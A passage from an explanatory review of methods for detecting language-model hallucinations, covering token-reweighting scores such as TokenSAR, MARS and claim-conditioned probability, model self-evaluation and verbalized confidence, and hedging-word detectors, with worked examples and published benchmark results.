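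TokenSAR = −Σ relevance(token) × ln P(token)

If the relevances in the bridge answer are 0.65 for "1931", 0.15 for "opened", 0.10 for "bridge" and 0.05 each for "The" and "in", TokenSAR is 0.56. This corresponds to a probability of 0.57, close to the 0.55 that the model gave "1931".

Duan and colleagues tested whether unimportant words matter in practice by measuring the relevance of tokens that the model OPT-13B wrote for CoQA questions. Most tokens had low relevance, and together these low-relevance tokens carried most of the uncertainty. Much of that total reflects how many such tokens there are, but the total is what matters for a sequence probability because it includes the uncertainty of every token.

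In the test of four chat models, TokenSAR had a mean AUROC of 0.678, well above the length-normalized score but only 0.003 above the raw one. A companion method, SentSAR, raised the AUROC to 0.727 by increasing the probability of samples that resemble the other samples. Combining the two gave 0.724. Most of the improvement therefore came from comparing samples, not from reweighting words. The combination did help with OPT-30B on CoQA, where each method alone scored 0.723 and both together scored 0.748.

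MARS, the method of Bakman and colleagues, takes the question into account. Asked which planet is known as the Red Planet, a model might answer "Mars is known as the Red Planet", where only "Mars" answers the question. MARS multiplies the token probabilities after raising each to its own power:

Weight of a token = 1/(2L) + importance/2

The importances add up to one, so half of the weight is spread evenly across the words and half depends on meaning. If "1931" had all the importance in the bridge answer, its weight would be 0.6, every other word's weight would be 0.1, and the score would be 0.59.

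Bakman and colleagues measure each phrase's importance with a model trained to assess whether a given answer matches a correct one. They treat the full answer as correct, remove one phrase and use the model to score what remains. The lower the score, the more important the phrase. They then amplify the differences, so that if removing one phrase lowers the score by 0.05 more than removing another, the first phrase gets about 150 times the importance of the second. To save computation, they also trained a single model of 110 million parameters to find the phrases and their importances in one pass.

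Working with phrases matters because a word can span several tokens. If a model answers "Shakespeare" in two tokens, "Shake" and "speare", the second is almost certain once the first is there. With Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, giving a phrase's importance entirely to its most certain token lowered the AUROC from 0.751 to 0.699, while giving it to the least certain token made almost no difference.

Bakman and colleagues tested five models on three sets of questions. For scores based on a single answer, replacing length normalization with MARS raised the AUROC by 2.8 points on average and by 5.8 at most. Plain semantic entropy still scored higher than single-answer MARS in all 15 combinations of model and question set, by 0.8 to 6 points, but they conclude that MARS makes single-answer scores competitive with it. MARS takes less computation because it needs no further answers and its extra model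 is about 1.5% of the size of a 7-billion-parameter one.

The benefit nearly disappeared on 415 medical questions, where MARS raised the single-answer score only from 0.624 to 0.629. Bakman and colleagues suggest that medical answers often need several sentences of explanation, while trivia answers usually fit in one. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces models' knowledge back to their training data, still uses MARS in place of length normalization.

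### Keywords and inherited errors

*Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) scores only names, dates and other entities, plus ordinary nouns, which a language-processing program identifies. In the bridge answer, this leaves "bridge" and "1931". Each word's score is its negative logprob plus a term that grows with the number of plausible alternatives at that position.

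Reweighting separate words cannot correct the high probability a model may give to an error it repeats. One model wrote that the gymnast Mackenzie Caquatto competed at the 2012 Summer Olympics, which is false, and repeated the claim two sentences later. The second "2012" had a much higher probability than the first because the model was continuing a text that already contained the error. Zhang and colleagues therefore pass uncertainty from earlier keywords to later ones using attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. A keyword that draws heavily on an earlier keyword with a high uncertainty score receives part of that score as a penalty. A constant below one makes the penalty fade as it passes from word to word.

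True words can also have low probabilities. After "Caquatto was born in", the model divides probability between the correct year, 1992, and places such as West Chester and Coral Springs. Zhang and colleagues insert the type of entity, here a date, before the word, so the model chooses mainly among dates. With this label, the probability of "West" fell to 0.03. They also raise the probabilities of rare words, which models tend to underestimate.

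An open model can serve as a proxy for all these calculations by computing the probability it would have given each token in the finished text. The method can therefore be used on text from closed models. It assumes that a capable proxy will assign low probability to false statements, so the score reflects what the proxy has learned and not how uncertain the original model was.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method, which needs no sampling, on the 238 GPT-3 passages that Manakul and colleagues collected for SelfCheckGPT. With LLaMA-30B as the proxy, they report an area under the precision–recall curve of 89.8, against 87.3 for a combination of SelfCheckGPT variants, and a correlation with human ratings of 0.77, against 0.69. SelfCheckGPT's later entailment and prompting variants, which do need sampling, scored higher than this method on the same passages.

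### Claim-conditioned probability

The entity label in the Caquatto example removes competition between different kinds of statement. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, build a whole detector on that idea. They distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that affect the probability of the next word:

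- **Claim type:** the model could state a different kind of fact next, such as where the bridge is instead of when it opened.
- **Surface form:** the model could express the same fact in other words, such as "art" or "painting" for a field of study.
- **Claim value:** the model could give a different answer to the same point, such as 1928 instead of 1931.

Only uncertainty about the value suggests a factual error. Claim-conditioned probability, or CCP, is meant to measure this and leave out the rest. It works in five steps:

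1. For each word, take the ten most probable words at that position, including the one the model wrote.
2. Put each alternative in place of the written word and use an entailment model to compare the new text with the original.
3. Sort the alternatives. One that entails the original has the same meaning. One that contradicts it gives a different value for the same kind of claim. A neutral one belongs to a different kind of claim, and the program discards it.
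4. Divide the probability of the entailing words by the probability of the entailing and contradicting words together.
5. Multiply the results for all words in the claim. Function words such as "the" and "in" count as 1.

For a single word, the formula is:

CCP(word) = P(entailing) / [P(entailing) + P(contradicting)]

In the bridge answer, suppose "opened" and its synonyms have a total probability of 0.60, and contradicting words such as "closed" have 0.02. Where the year appears, "1931" has a probability of 0.55, other years together have 0.25, and the remaining 0.20 belongs to words such as "London", which would make the sentence a claim about place.

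| Word | Probability | Entailing | Contradicting | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.60 | – | – | 1 |
| bridge | 0.70 | – | none | 1 |
| opened | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.968 |
| in | 0.90 | – | – | 1 |
| 1931 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.688 |

The product is 0.665, so the uncertainty of the claim is 1 − 0.665 = 0.335. The length-normalized probability is similar, at 0.636, but it depends on all five words, whereas nearly all the uncertainty in the CCP score comes from the year. Shortening the reply to "1931" would hardly change the result, giving a CCP of 0.688. The figure for the year is also close to the sampling result, in which three of the five further answers gave 1931.

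For a longer text, Fadeeva and colleagues split the answer into short claims and find the words that express each one. They then compute one score per claim and highlight the words of claims that score above a cut-off. In one example, a model wrote that Madonna had won 20 Grammy Awards. CCP flagged this incorrect number, while the sequence probability flagged a true claim.

### The biography tests

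Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian, using 100 prompts for each language and seven models in all. GPT-4 split the texts into claims. For English, the automatic fact-checker FactScore compared the claims with Wikipedia and labelled 71% to 89% of them as supported, depending on the model. The table gives the AUROC for finding unsupported claims. Token entropy here means the highest entropy over possible next tokens at any point in the claim.

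| Detector | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 13B | Jais 13B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Sequence probability | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Token entropy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| P(True) | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

For the other languages, two people checked each claim against Wikipedia and accepted it only if both found it supported. CCP scored higher than the sequence probability for Yi 6B in Chinese (0.64 against 0.52), Jais 13B in Arabic (0.66 against 0.59) and Vikhr 7B in Russian (0.68 against 0.63). For GPT-4 in Arabic, CCP scored 0.56 and the sequence probability 0.55, but that comparison includes only about 15 false claims, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

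The absolute scores are modest, and many of the gaps between CCP and the other methods are close to the reported margins of error. But CCP came first for every model and language, which would be unlikely if the correction did nothing.

People also labelled 100 English claims by Vicuna. Against these labels, CCP had an AUROC of 0.78 and FactScore 0.72, even though FactScore can consult Wikipedia. Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores can compete with fact-checking tools, but the evidence is weak because the set has only about 30 false claims. All five detectors did slightly better against the human labels than against the automatic ones, which suggests that errors in the automatic labels lower the English scores.

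Of the variations tested, changing the text given to the entailment model affected CCP's AUROC most. The AUROC was 0.66 with only the earlier words of the same claim as context, but 0.59 with the whole sentence up to that point, because the shared text outweighed the one changed word and the model labelled too many alternatives as entailing. Treating function words like any others lowered the AUROC by 0.03. An entailment model with 22 million parameters worked as well as one with 350 million.

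### Finding the false words

A score for each word can show where in an answer a hallucination lies, which comparing whole samples cannot easily do. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, using 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They divided the text into 18,785 short units, such as "March 9, 1941" or "he", and labelled 15% of them as hallucinated. The table shows the results when Llama 3 8B computed the probabilities. Precision and recall are for the cut-off that best balances the two.

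| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| TokenSAR weighting | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Keyword focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The keyword method of Zhang and colleagues did best with all 17 models that Yeh and colleagues tried, and larger models rarely improved any of the scores. Part of the method's lead comes from neutral words such as "he" and "on", which it scores as zero by design and the labels count as correct. It flagged far too many names, including correct ones such as the film title "A Bronx Tale". Even at its best cut-off, more than six in ten of its flags were false alarms.

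CCP did no better than the plain token probability here, and its best cut-off effectively flagged everything. This is weak evidence against CCP as designed, because Yeh and colleagues gave the entailment model the preceding text as context, which resembles the version that did badly in the tests by Fadeeva and colleagues, and they do not mention exempting function words. They also used other models to score text that ChatGPT wrote. Fadeeva and colleagues had already objected to this because a proxy model might have written something different at each point.

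TokenSAR failed for a different reason. When "Santa Cruz" is in a sentence, deleting either "Santa" or "Cruz" barely changes the sentence's meaning, so both words get little weight and the method misses errors in the name. MARS avoids this problem by removing whole phrases.

Hallucinations are also more common late in a sentence, affecting 36% of the last six words compared with 9% of the first six. But token probabilities are lower early in a sentence, because a model has many ways to begin it and fewer ways to finish it. Relying on them therefore causes false alarms near the start and misses errors near the end. Passing uncertainty from earlier words to later ones reduced the misses, but it also penalized true words that followed doubtful ones.

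### Corrections that use attention

*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) develops the idea of carrying uncertainty forward. Its method, RAUQ, uses attention heads, the parts of a model that each compute their own set of attention weights. In a small number of heads, attention drops sharply when the model writes a hallucinated token. RAUQ selects such heads and uses their weights to pass uncertainty from one token to the next, without sampling.

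*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) reports that RAUQ beats the best earlier methods with little computation. It also notes that nearly all tests of such detectors use questions written to measure general ability, which makes it hard to tell what kind of hallucination a detector finds. Other researchers train a small classifier on token probabilities or attention weights. Chen, Chen and colleagues add a graph of semantic relations to the output probabilities in *Enhancing Uncertainty Modeling with Semantic Graph for Hallucination Detection*.

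TokenSAR and MARS need only the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. CCP also needs the most probable alternatives at each position. RAUQ needs attention weights, so it works only on models whose internals users can inspect.

### Where the corrections fail

The main advantage of these scores is that they need only one answer. For the biographies, CCP added 3% to 8% to the running time, depending on the entailment model. That figure excludes splitting the text into claims, which Fadeeva and colleagues did with GPT-4. A short answer that makes only one claim, like the one about the bridge, does not need to be split.

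The number of available alternatives limits CCP. OpenAI's interface returned only five per position, which Fadeeva and colleagues suggest as a reason for CCP's low score on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In their check, however, going from ten alternatives to five lowered the score by only 0.02, and the other detectors also did poorly on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the limit is probably only a small part of the reason.

Errors by the entailment model can be more serious. If it labelled 1928 and the other competing years as neutral instead of contradicting, the program would discard them, and the CCP of "1931" would rise from 0.688 to 1, so the detector would treat a disputed year as certain. The opposite mistake, such as labelling a synonym of "opened" as a contradiction, would cause a false alarm.

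Every correction in this family relies on the model's own probabilities, so a falsehood the model has learned firmly can go undetected. If the model put 0.95 on 1931 and 0.02 on all other years together, CCP would be 0.98. The same can happen when a fact has changed since the training data ended. Reweighting can remove irrelevant uncertainty from the score, but it cannot add uncertainty that the probabilities lack. It may also change the ranking of answers less than one would expect from the formulas. In tests by Agnimo and colleagues, CCP ranked answers much as plain sequence probability did, with an average correlation of at least 0.78.

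## Can a model tell whether its own answer is right?

Self-reflection scores should not need correcting for an answer's length or wording, because the model judges the finished answer as a whole. "The bridge opened in 1931" and "It was inaugurated in 1931" should therefore get similar scores.

### Three ways to ask

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Their prompt gives the question and the model's answer, offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and stops where the model has to choose. The score is the probability the model gives to "(A)". Some probability can go to other tokens, so Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, count only the two options:

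P(True) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)]

If the model assigns a probability of 0.63 to "(A)" and 0.245 to "(B)" for the bridge answer, P(True) is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.245), or 0.72. The hallucination score is 1 − 0.72, or 0.28.

Kadavath and colleagues also tried showing the model several of its own samples before asking about one of them. For the bridge, the prompt would list 1931, 1931, 1931, 1928 and 1934 as "brainstormed ideas" and then ask whether 1931 is true. The model can then compare the answer with the alternatives. The list also shows which answer the model gives most often, so this version uses some of the same evidence as semantic entropy.

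Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, get a verbalized confidence by asking the model for an answer and a confidence together, defining confidence as how likely the answer is to be true. They also try asking for a confidence in each reasoning step and multiplying these, so five steps at 95% give 77%. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, ask for up to four guesses with a probability for each, and keep the guess with the highest probability.

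| Way of asking | Prompt in outline | Score for the bridge answer | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | Question, answer, "True or False?" | 0.72 | Token probabilities and one extra call |
| P(True) with samples | Question, several samples, one answer, "True or False?" | depends on the samples shown | Token probabilities, the samples and one extra call |
| Verbalized confidence | Question, "give your answer and your confidence" | 90% | Text only, often with no extra call |

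Both scores rate the false bridge answer as more likely right than wrong. A rule that withholds answers scoring below 80% would block this one if it used P(True) but not if it used stated confidence, so each score needs its own cut-off.

### When the probabilities are hidden

For models that hide their token probabilities, Tian and colleagues asked the True/False question ten times and used the share of "True" replies.

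Ten replies can give only eleven scores. If the model's real P(True) is 0.72, the share of "True" replies has a standard deviation of √(0.72 × 0.28 / 10), or about 0.14, so 0.6 and 0.9 would both be ordinary results. A hundred replies would reduce this to about 0.045 but take ten times as many calls. Ties are common near the top of the scale because an answer with a P(True) of 0.97 gets ten "True" replies about three times in four, and one with 0.90 gets them about one time in three.

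Sampling settings also distort the share of "True" replies. At a temperature of 0.5, a P(True) of 0.72 would produce "True" in about 87% of replies. Tian and colleagues sampled Claude's answers with its default setting, which considers only the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches 70%. With that setting, the same P(True) would produce "True" every time, because "True" alone exceeds 70%.

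### The first tests

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, filling in missing words and writing short programs. The largest model's answers were far more likely to be right when P(True) exceeded 0.5 than they were overall. Showing the model five samples helped on all the short-answer tasks, but less on programs and worked mathematics.

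P(True) was poorly calibrated without worked examples from the same task. Putting 20 examples with verdicts in the prompt improved the calibration but left the AUROC mostly unchanged.

Most of these were plain language models that had not yet been trained as assistants. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer, made the models' probabilities too extreme. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of tasks. With two options, that would change probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.76 and 0.24. It leaves the order of the P(True) scores unchanged, so it improves calibration but not detection.

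In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers, using about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each labelled with GPT-3's accuracy on that kind of problem. They then tested it on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. Stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by 16.4 percentage points on average, compared with 33.7 for the length-normalized probability of the answer and 38.4 for a trained method similar to P(True).

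On multiplication and division, the order reversed. Stated confidence was off by 19.0 points, the answer's probability by 9.4 and the trained True/False score by 7.1. A single confidence level, chosen on the training problems and used for every answer, was off by only 8.5. GPT-3 had learned to state a confidence, but that confidence was not reliably calibrated on other kinds of arithmetic.

Tian and colleagues found that assistants could do this without special training. The table gives ChatGPT's expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. A perfect score is zero.

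| Score | TriviaQA | Science questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "True" in ten replies | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Share of ten samples giving the most common answer | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Stated number, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Stated number, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

Asking for alternatives helped most on the two harder sets. Tian and colleagues borrowed the idea from psychology research showing that considering the opposite reduces people's overconfidence. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern, and its error on the science questions fell from 0.201 with one guess to 0.056 with four. Reasoning step by step before answering did not help.

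Better calibration did not always make it easier to pick out wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, Tian and colleagues also measured ChatGPT's average accuracy as they rejected more and more of its least confident answers. Asking for four guesses instead of one roughly halved the calibration error, but this average fell from 0.545 to 0.455. Part of the drop may be because the model can give different answers when it has to list several.

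### Confidence that barely moves

Xiong and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion in the same year, after testing five models on eight sets of questions about mathematics, common sense, dates, counting, law and ethics. Most stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, whether the answers were right or wrong.

| Model | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
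| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because a model that nearly always states about 90% confidence looks well calibrated on questions it gets right 90% of the time and badly overconfident on harder ones. Tian and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.024 for GPT-4 on TriviaQA, while Xiong and colleagues measured 0.310 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when they asked for an answer without reasoning.

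When GPT-4 reasoned before answering, its accuracy on GSM8K rose to 93.6% and its calibration error fell to 0.064. But its stated confidence was 100% for every answer. The calibration error fell only because more answers were correct, and the confidence scores could not separate the remaining wrong answers from the right ones.

On the same problems, GPT-3.5's stated confidence after reasoning had an AUROC of 0.548, while agreement among five of its samples had an AUROC of 0.927. The gap was smaller elsewhere, and the averages over five sets of questions were 0.564 for stated confidence and 0.730 for agreement. Sampling works particularly well for arithmetic because a mistake in the working tends to produce a different number each time.

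### Training a model to state its doubt

Overconfidence of this kind is partly a matter of training. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model on factual reasoning with a reward that depends on its stated confidence p. A right answer earns 2p − p² and a wrong one −p². If the chance of being right is q, the expected reward is:

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

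The model's average score is highest when its stated confidence equals its chance of being right, so exaggerating lowers the score. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% scores 0.49 on average, stating 90% scores 0.45 and stating 100% scores 0.40.

Training cut the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy went from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers that the model gave with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, was 0.166. Stating 36% every time would have scored about 0.23, so the model's confidence must have distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent, beyond simply being lower overall.

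Guo and colleagues separately trained a model to write a marker of uncertainty while reasoning. Across six sets of questions, the share of wrong answers that carried the marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. The marker appears early enough for a program to look up the facts before the model answers. Both methods require control over the model's training, so customers of a closed service cannot use them.

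### Do larger models judge themselves better?

Kadavath and colleagues found that self-evaluation improved with model size, and GPT-4 was ahead in tests by Xiong and colleagues. Kapikiran and colleagues found no such trend among five newer models, from Ministral with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1. The table gives their plain P(True) results for those two models. MMLU covers academic subjects, and MedMCQA uses questions from medical entrance exams.

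| Questions | GPT-4.1: right answers | GPT-4.1: AUROC | Ministral 3B: right answers | Ministral 3B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 0.71 | 36.5% | 0.57 |
| MMLU | 55.8% | 0.62 | 34.9% | 0.67 |
| MedMCQA | 42.2% | 0.64 | 20.2% | 0.65 |

Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that a model does not need to be highly capable to assess its own reliability. However, their comparison favors the small model because each model judged only its own answers. A model that gets four in five medical questions wrong probably makes many crude mistakes, which are easier to spot. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models.

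The study also tested whether it helps to show the model its other samples. When a prompt asked about each of four candidate answers, including the other candidates slightly improved results on Ministral, with gains of up to 0.03 on two of the three sets and no change on the third. On GPT-4.1, it worsened results on two sets and improved them on one. The benefit that Kadavath and colleagues saw in 2022 may therefore not hold for more recent assistants.

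Adding "None of the above" when the model chose between its candidate answers worked more reliably. The program treated any probability the model gave that option as a sign of doubt, which raised the AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons. In 2022, the same option had harmed accuracy and calibration because the models were reluctant to choose it. Kapikiran and colleagues avoid that problem by never counting it as an answer.

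### Judging with the knowledge that produced the error

The main objection to self-reflection is that a model checks its answer against the same knowledge that produced it. If the training text gave 1931 as the year for the bridge and that year is wrong, the model will write 1931 and then confirm it. Better prompts can't fix this, because the model never learned the right year.

Evidence from models' internal states supports this objection. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) gave four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters questions about mathematics and films. Lu kept one right and one wrong answer to each question and asked the model whether each was correct. The cases of interest were conflicts, where the model rejected a right answer or endorsed a wrong one.

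Lu built a signal that separated right answers from wrong ones in one subject, using activations from the end of each answer, taken before the model had seen the request for a verdict. Lu then applied the signal to cases in the other subject where the model had endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a right one. In all eight comparisons, the signal ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones, so it largely tracked what the model would endorse rather than which answers were right.

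This suggests that the model's answer to the True/False question partly reflects an assessment it had already made, rather than a fresh check. Lu selected cases in which the model was confident in a mistaken verdict, so the experiment does not show how common such cases are. P(True) works at all because the model's verdict is usually correct.

Checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Solving an equation may take many steps, but checking a proposed solution takes one substitution. Kadavath and colleagues compared the accuracy of all a model's answers with the accuracy of those it judged correct. The gap widened as models grew, which they took to mean that checking improves faster than answering.

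The reply is more convincing for mathematics and programming than for a date. A bridge's opening year has no steps for the model to recheck, so any gain has to come from recognizing the right year when it appears. This may help if the model has seen both 1928 and 1931 in connection with the bridge, but it cannot help if the model has learned only 1931.

Xiong and colleagues asked the model for its confidence in a separate conversation from the one in which it answered. This had the most consistent advantage of the prompts they tested on GPT-4, though no prompt was best in every case. Tian and colleagues found that asking in a second turn of the same conversation made ChatGPT's calibration worse, with its error on TriviaQA rising from 0.068 to 0.131. A separate conversation removes the earlier reasoning that could bias the model toward its answer, but doesn't give the model any new knowledge.

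### Does confidence follow competence or cues?

A model could also produce plausible confidence scores by estimating how hard a question is in general, rather than how likely it is to answer correctly itself. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models pretrained on different texts. They trained each model to predict, before answering, whether it would get a trivia question right.

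On questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average prediction was 46.3% and B's was 40.9%. On questions that only B answered correctly, A's was 40.8% and B's was 47.7%. Each model's average was therefore higher on the questions that only it answered correctly, but only by 5 to 7 percentage points. Much of such a score may reflect the general difficulty of the question.

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) tested how these models respond to statements of confidence inserted into that chain of thought. They stopped a model near the end of its reasoning, added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", and let it continue. The model could then answer alone or call a tool for help.

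Across nine open models and two sets of questions, the models used tools more often after the sentence of doubt than after the sentence of confidence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points. A median of 42% of the changed decisions matched what the model could do alone, meaning that it used a tool where it would have failed or answered without one where it would have succeeded. Choosing at random which decisions to change would have lowered this figure by only 2 points.

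The experiment measured how models act on a sentence that someone else supplied, not whether the confidence they state themselves is accurate. But it shows that words about confidence can steer a reasoning model almost regardless of its competence. Prompts for a confidence score should therefore use the same wording for every answer and contain no hints about how sure the model ought to be.

### Asking a different model

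A second model can judge the answer instead, using only the answer's text. It may have learned that the bridge opened in 1928 even if the first model did not. The score then depends on the second model's knowledge and no longer measures the first model's uncertainty. In the exchanges that Kadavath and colleagues ran, larger models were better judges.

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested current judges on 9,852 texts, most of them written by other models. They compared gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, with five "decision models", one of which was gpt-6-luna. Decision models choose between fixed verdicts and return a probability for each without writing any text. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hallucinations a judge catches and the share of sound texts it passes, so guessing gives 50%. The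 last column is for pplx, the best decision model on four of the five kinds of error.

| Kind of error | gpt-6-sol | gpt-6-luna | pplx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts a known fact | 81.6% | 77.8% | 78.9% |
| Invents or overstates a fact | 82.1% | 82.7% | 79.9% |
| Departs from the supplied source | 82.7% | 64.0% | 82.7% |
| Contradicts itself | 77.1% | 67.0% | 73.3% |
| Breaks an instruction | 78.9% | 54.2% | 71.1% |

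Detectors with equal scores can make opposite kinds of errors. On texts that should follow a source, gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% of hallucinations but wrongly flagged 28.8% of sound texts, while pplx missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. A user more concerned about missed hallucinations would choose gpt-6-sol, and one more concerned about false alarms would choose pplx, which also cost about 0.5% as much.

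No model in the study judged its own answers, so the study cannot show how much using a different model as the judge helps. In one of the sets, the errors were also artificial. GPT-4o had inserted one false statement into each text, and a judge may find these easier or harder to notice than a model's natural mistakes. If two models have learned the same misconception from similar training texts, using one to judge the other doesn't help catch it.

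Overconfidence also appeared when gpt-6-sol judged someone else's text. Its stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points. It gave 88% of its verdicts with at least 90% confidence, and these contained 69% of its mistakes. A person who rechecked only the other 12% would find fewer than a third of the mistakes.

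## Do hedging words show that an answer is likely to be wrong?

Linguistic markers express uncertainty in words, as in "I think it was 1931", rather than as a percentage. They can appear in the answer itself, so a detector that looks for them needs only the text of one answer, whereas self-reflection requires asking the model about its answer. The detector works only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong. It would miss the false answer "The bridge opened in 1931" because that answer contains no hedge.

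### From words to a score

The simplest method looks for words from a list, such as "probably", "might" and "I think". A list can miss many ways of expressing doubt. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), Terranova, Birch and Ross had GPT-5 mini phrase answers at four levels of confidence, then compared the English wordings with a list of hedges from linguistics. Only 67.5% of the wordings contained a listed term, although some of the others expressed confidence, so a list of hedges should not match them. A crude list can also flag words that express no doubt, such as "May" in "The bridge opened in May 1931".

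Another method gives each phrase a number, which can come from surveying people. In a survey cited by Liu and Cohan (2026) in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, the median respondent took "almost certain" to mean 95%, "probably" 70% and "unlikely" 20%. But people disagree widely about some phrases. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), by Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

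The numbers can also come from the model's own record. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, compute them from a set of questions with known answers:

Marker confidence = right answers containing the marker / all answers containing the marker

If "I think" appears in 100 answers and 60 of them are right, every later answer with "I think" gets a confidence of 0.6. This works even if the model uses the phrase differently from people, as long as it does so consistently.

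A third method has another model rate how decisive the answer sounds, from 0 to 1. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) used Llama 4 Maverick as the judge in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. Their instructions include sample ratings for answers about a television episode. An answer with "I think" gets 0.8, one that names a single episode but hedges three times gets 0.6, one that names two possible episodes gets 0.5, and "I don't know" gets 0. The judge therefore has to consider vagueness as well as hedging words.

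The table shows how each hallucination score changes if the bridge answer begins with "I think", assuming that 80% of the unhedged answers in the calibration set were right and that the judge rates the unhedged bridge answer as fully decisive.

| Method | "The bridge opened in 1931" | "I think the bridge opened in 1931" |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0 | 1 |
| Learned phrase values | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Decisiveness judge | 0 | 0.2 |

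None of these scores depends on the year, so "I think the bridge opened in 1928" would also score 1, 0.4 and 0.2. This true but hedged answer would therefore look riskier than the false, unhedged one.

### Hedging on request

The main evidence for markers comes from Tao and colleagues, who tested 80 models, ranging from 0.6 to 671 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from mathematics to law. They used a single prompt to request a short explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and to instruct the model to hedge if it was uncertain. They then computed three scores from the same reply: the length-normalized token probability, the stated number, and the judge's rating of the wording. They deleted the stated number before the judge saw the reply. The table gives results for six of the models, with a dash where token probabilities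 were unavailable.

| Model | Right answers | AUROC: token probability | AUROC: stated number | AUROC: hedging | Calibration error: token probability | Calibration error: stated number | Calibration error: hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.074 | 0.176 | 0.166 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.2% | – | 0.755 | 0.747 | – | 0.119 | 0.118 |
| Grok 3 | 77.4% | 0.703 | 0.790 | 0.774 | 0.164 | 0.081 | 0.097 |
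| Qwen3 32B | 69.7% | 0.688 | 0.689 | 0.705 | 0.149 | 0.228 | 0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9% | 0.539 | 0.599 | 0.755 | 0.366 | 0.361 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 24.8% | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.763 | 0.579 | 0.663 | 0.356 |

Averaged over all the models, hedging beat the next-best score by roughly 10% on both AUROC and calibration error. But its AUROC advantage was largest on small models. On GPT-4.1 it tied with the stated number, and on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 it did slightly worse.

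Part of the advantage on small models has little to do with hedging. Tao and colleagues found that these models often ignored the instructions or gave no sign of how certain they were. The judge tended to rate such replies as uncertain, and many of them were wrong, so detecting failures to follow instructions improved the score. The researchers also dropped an average of 17% of replies because a program could not extract an answer or a score.

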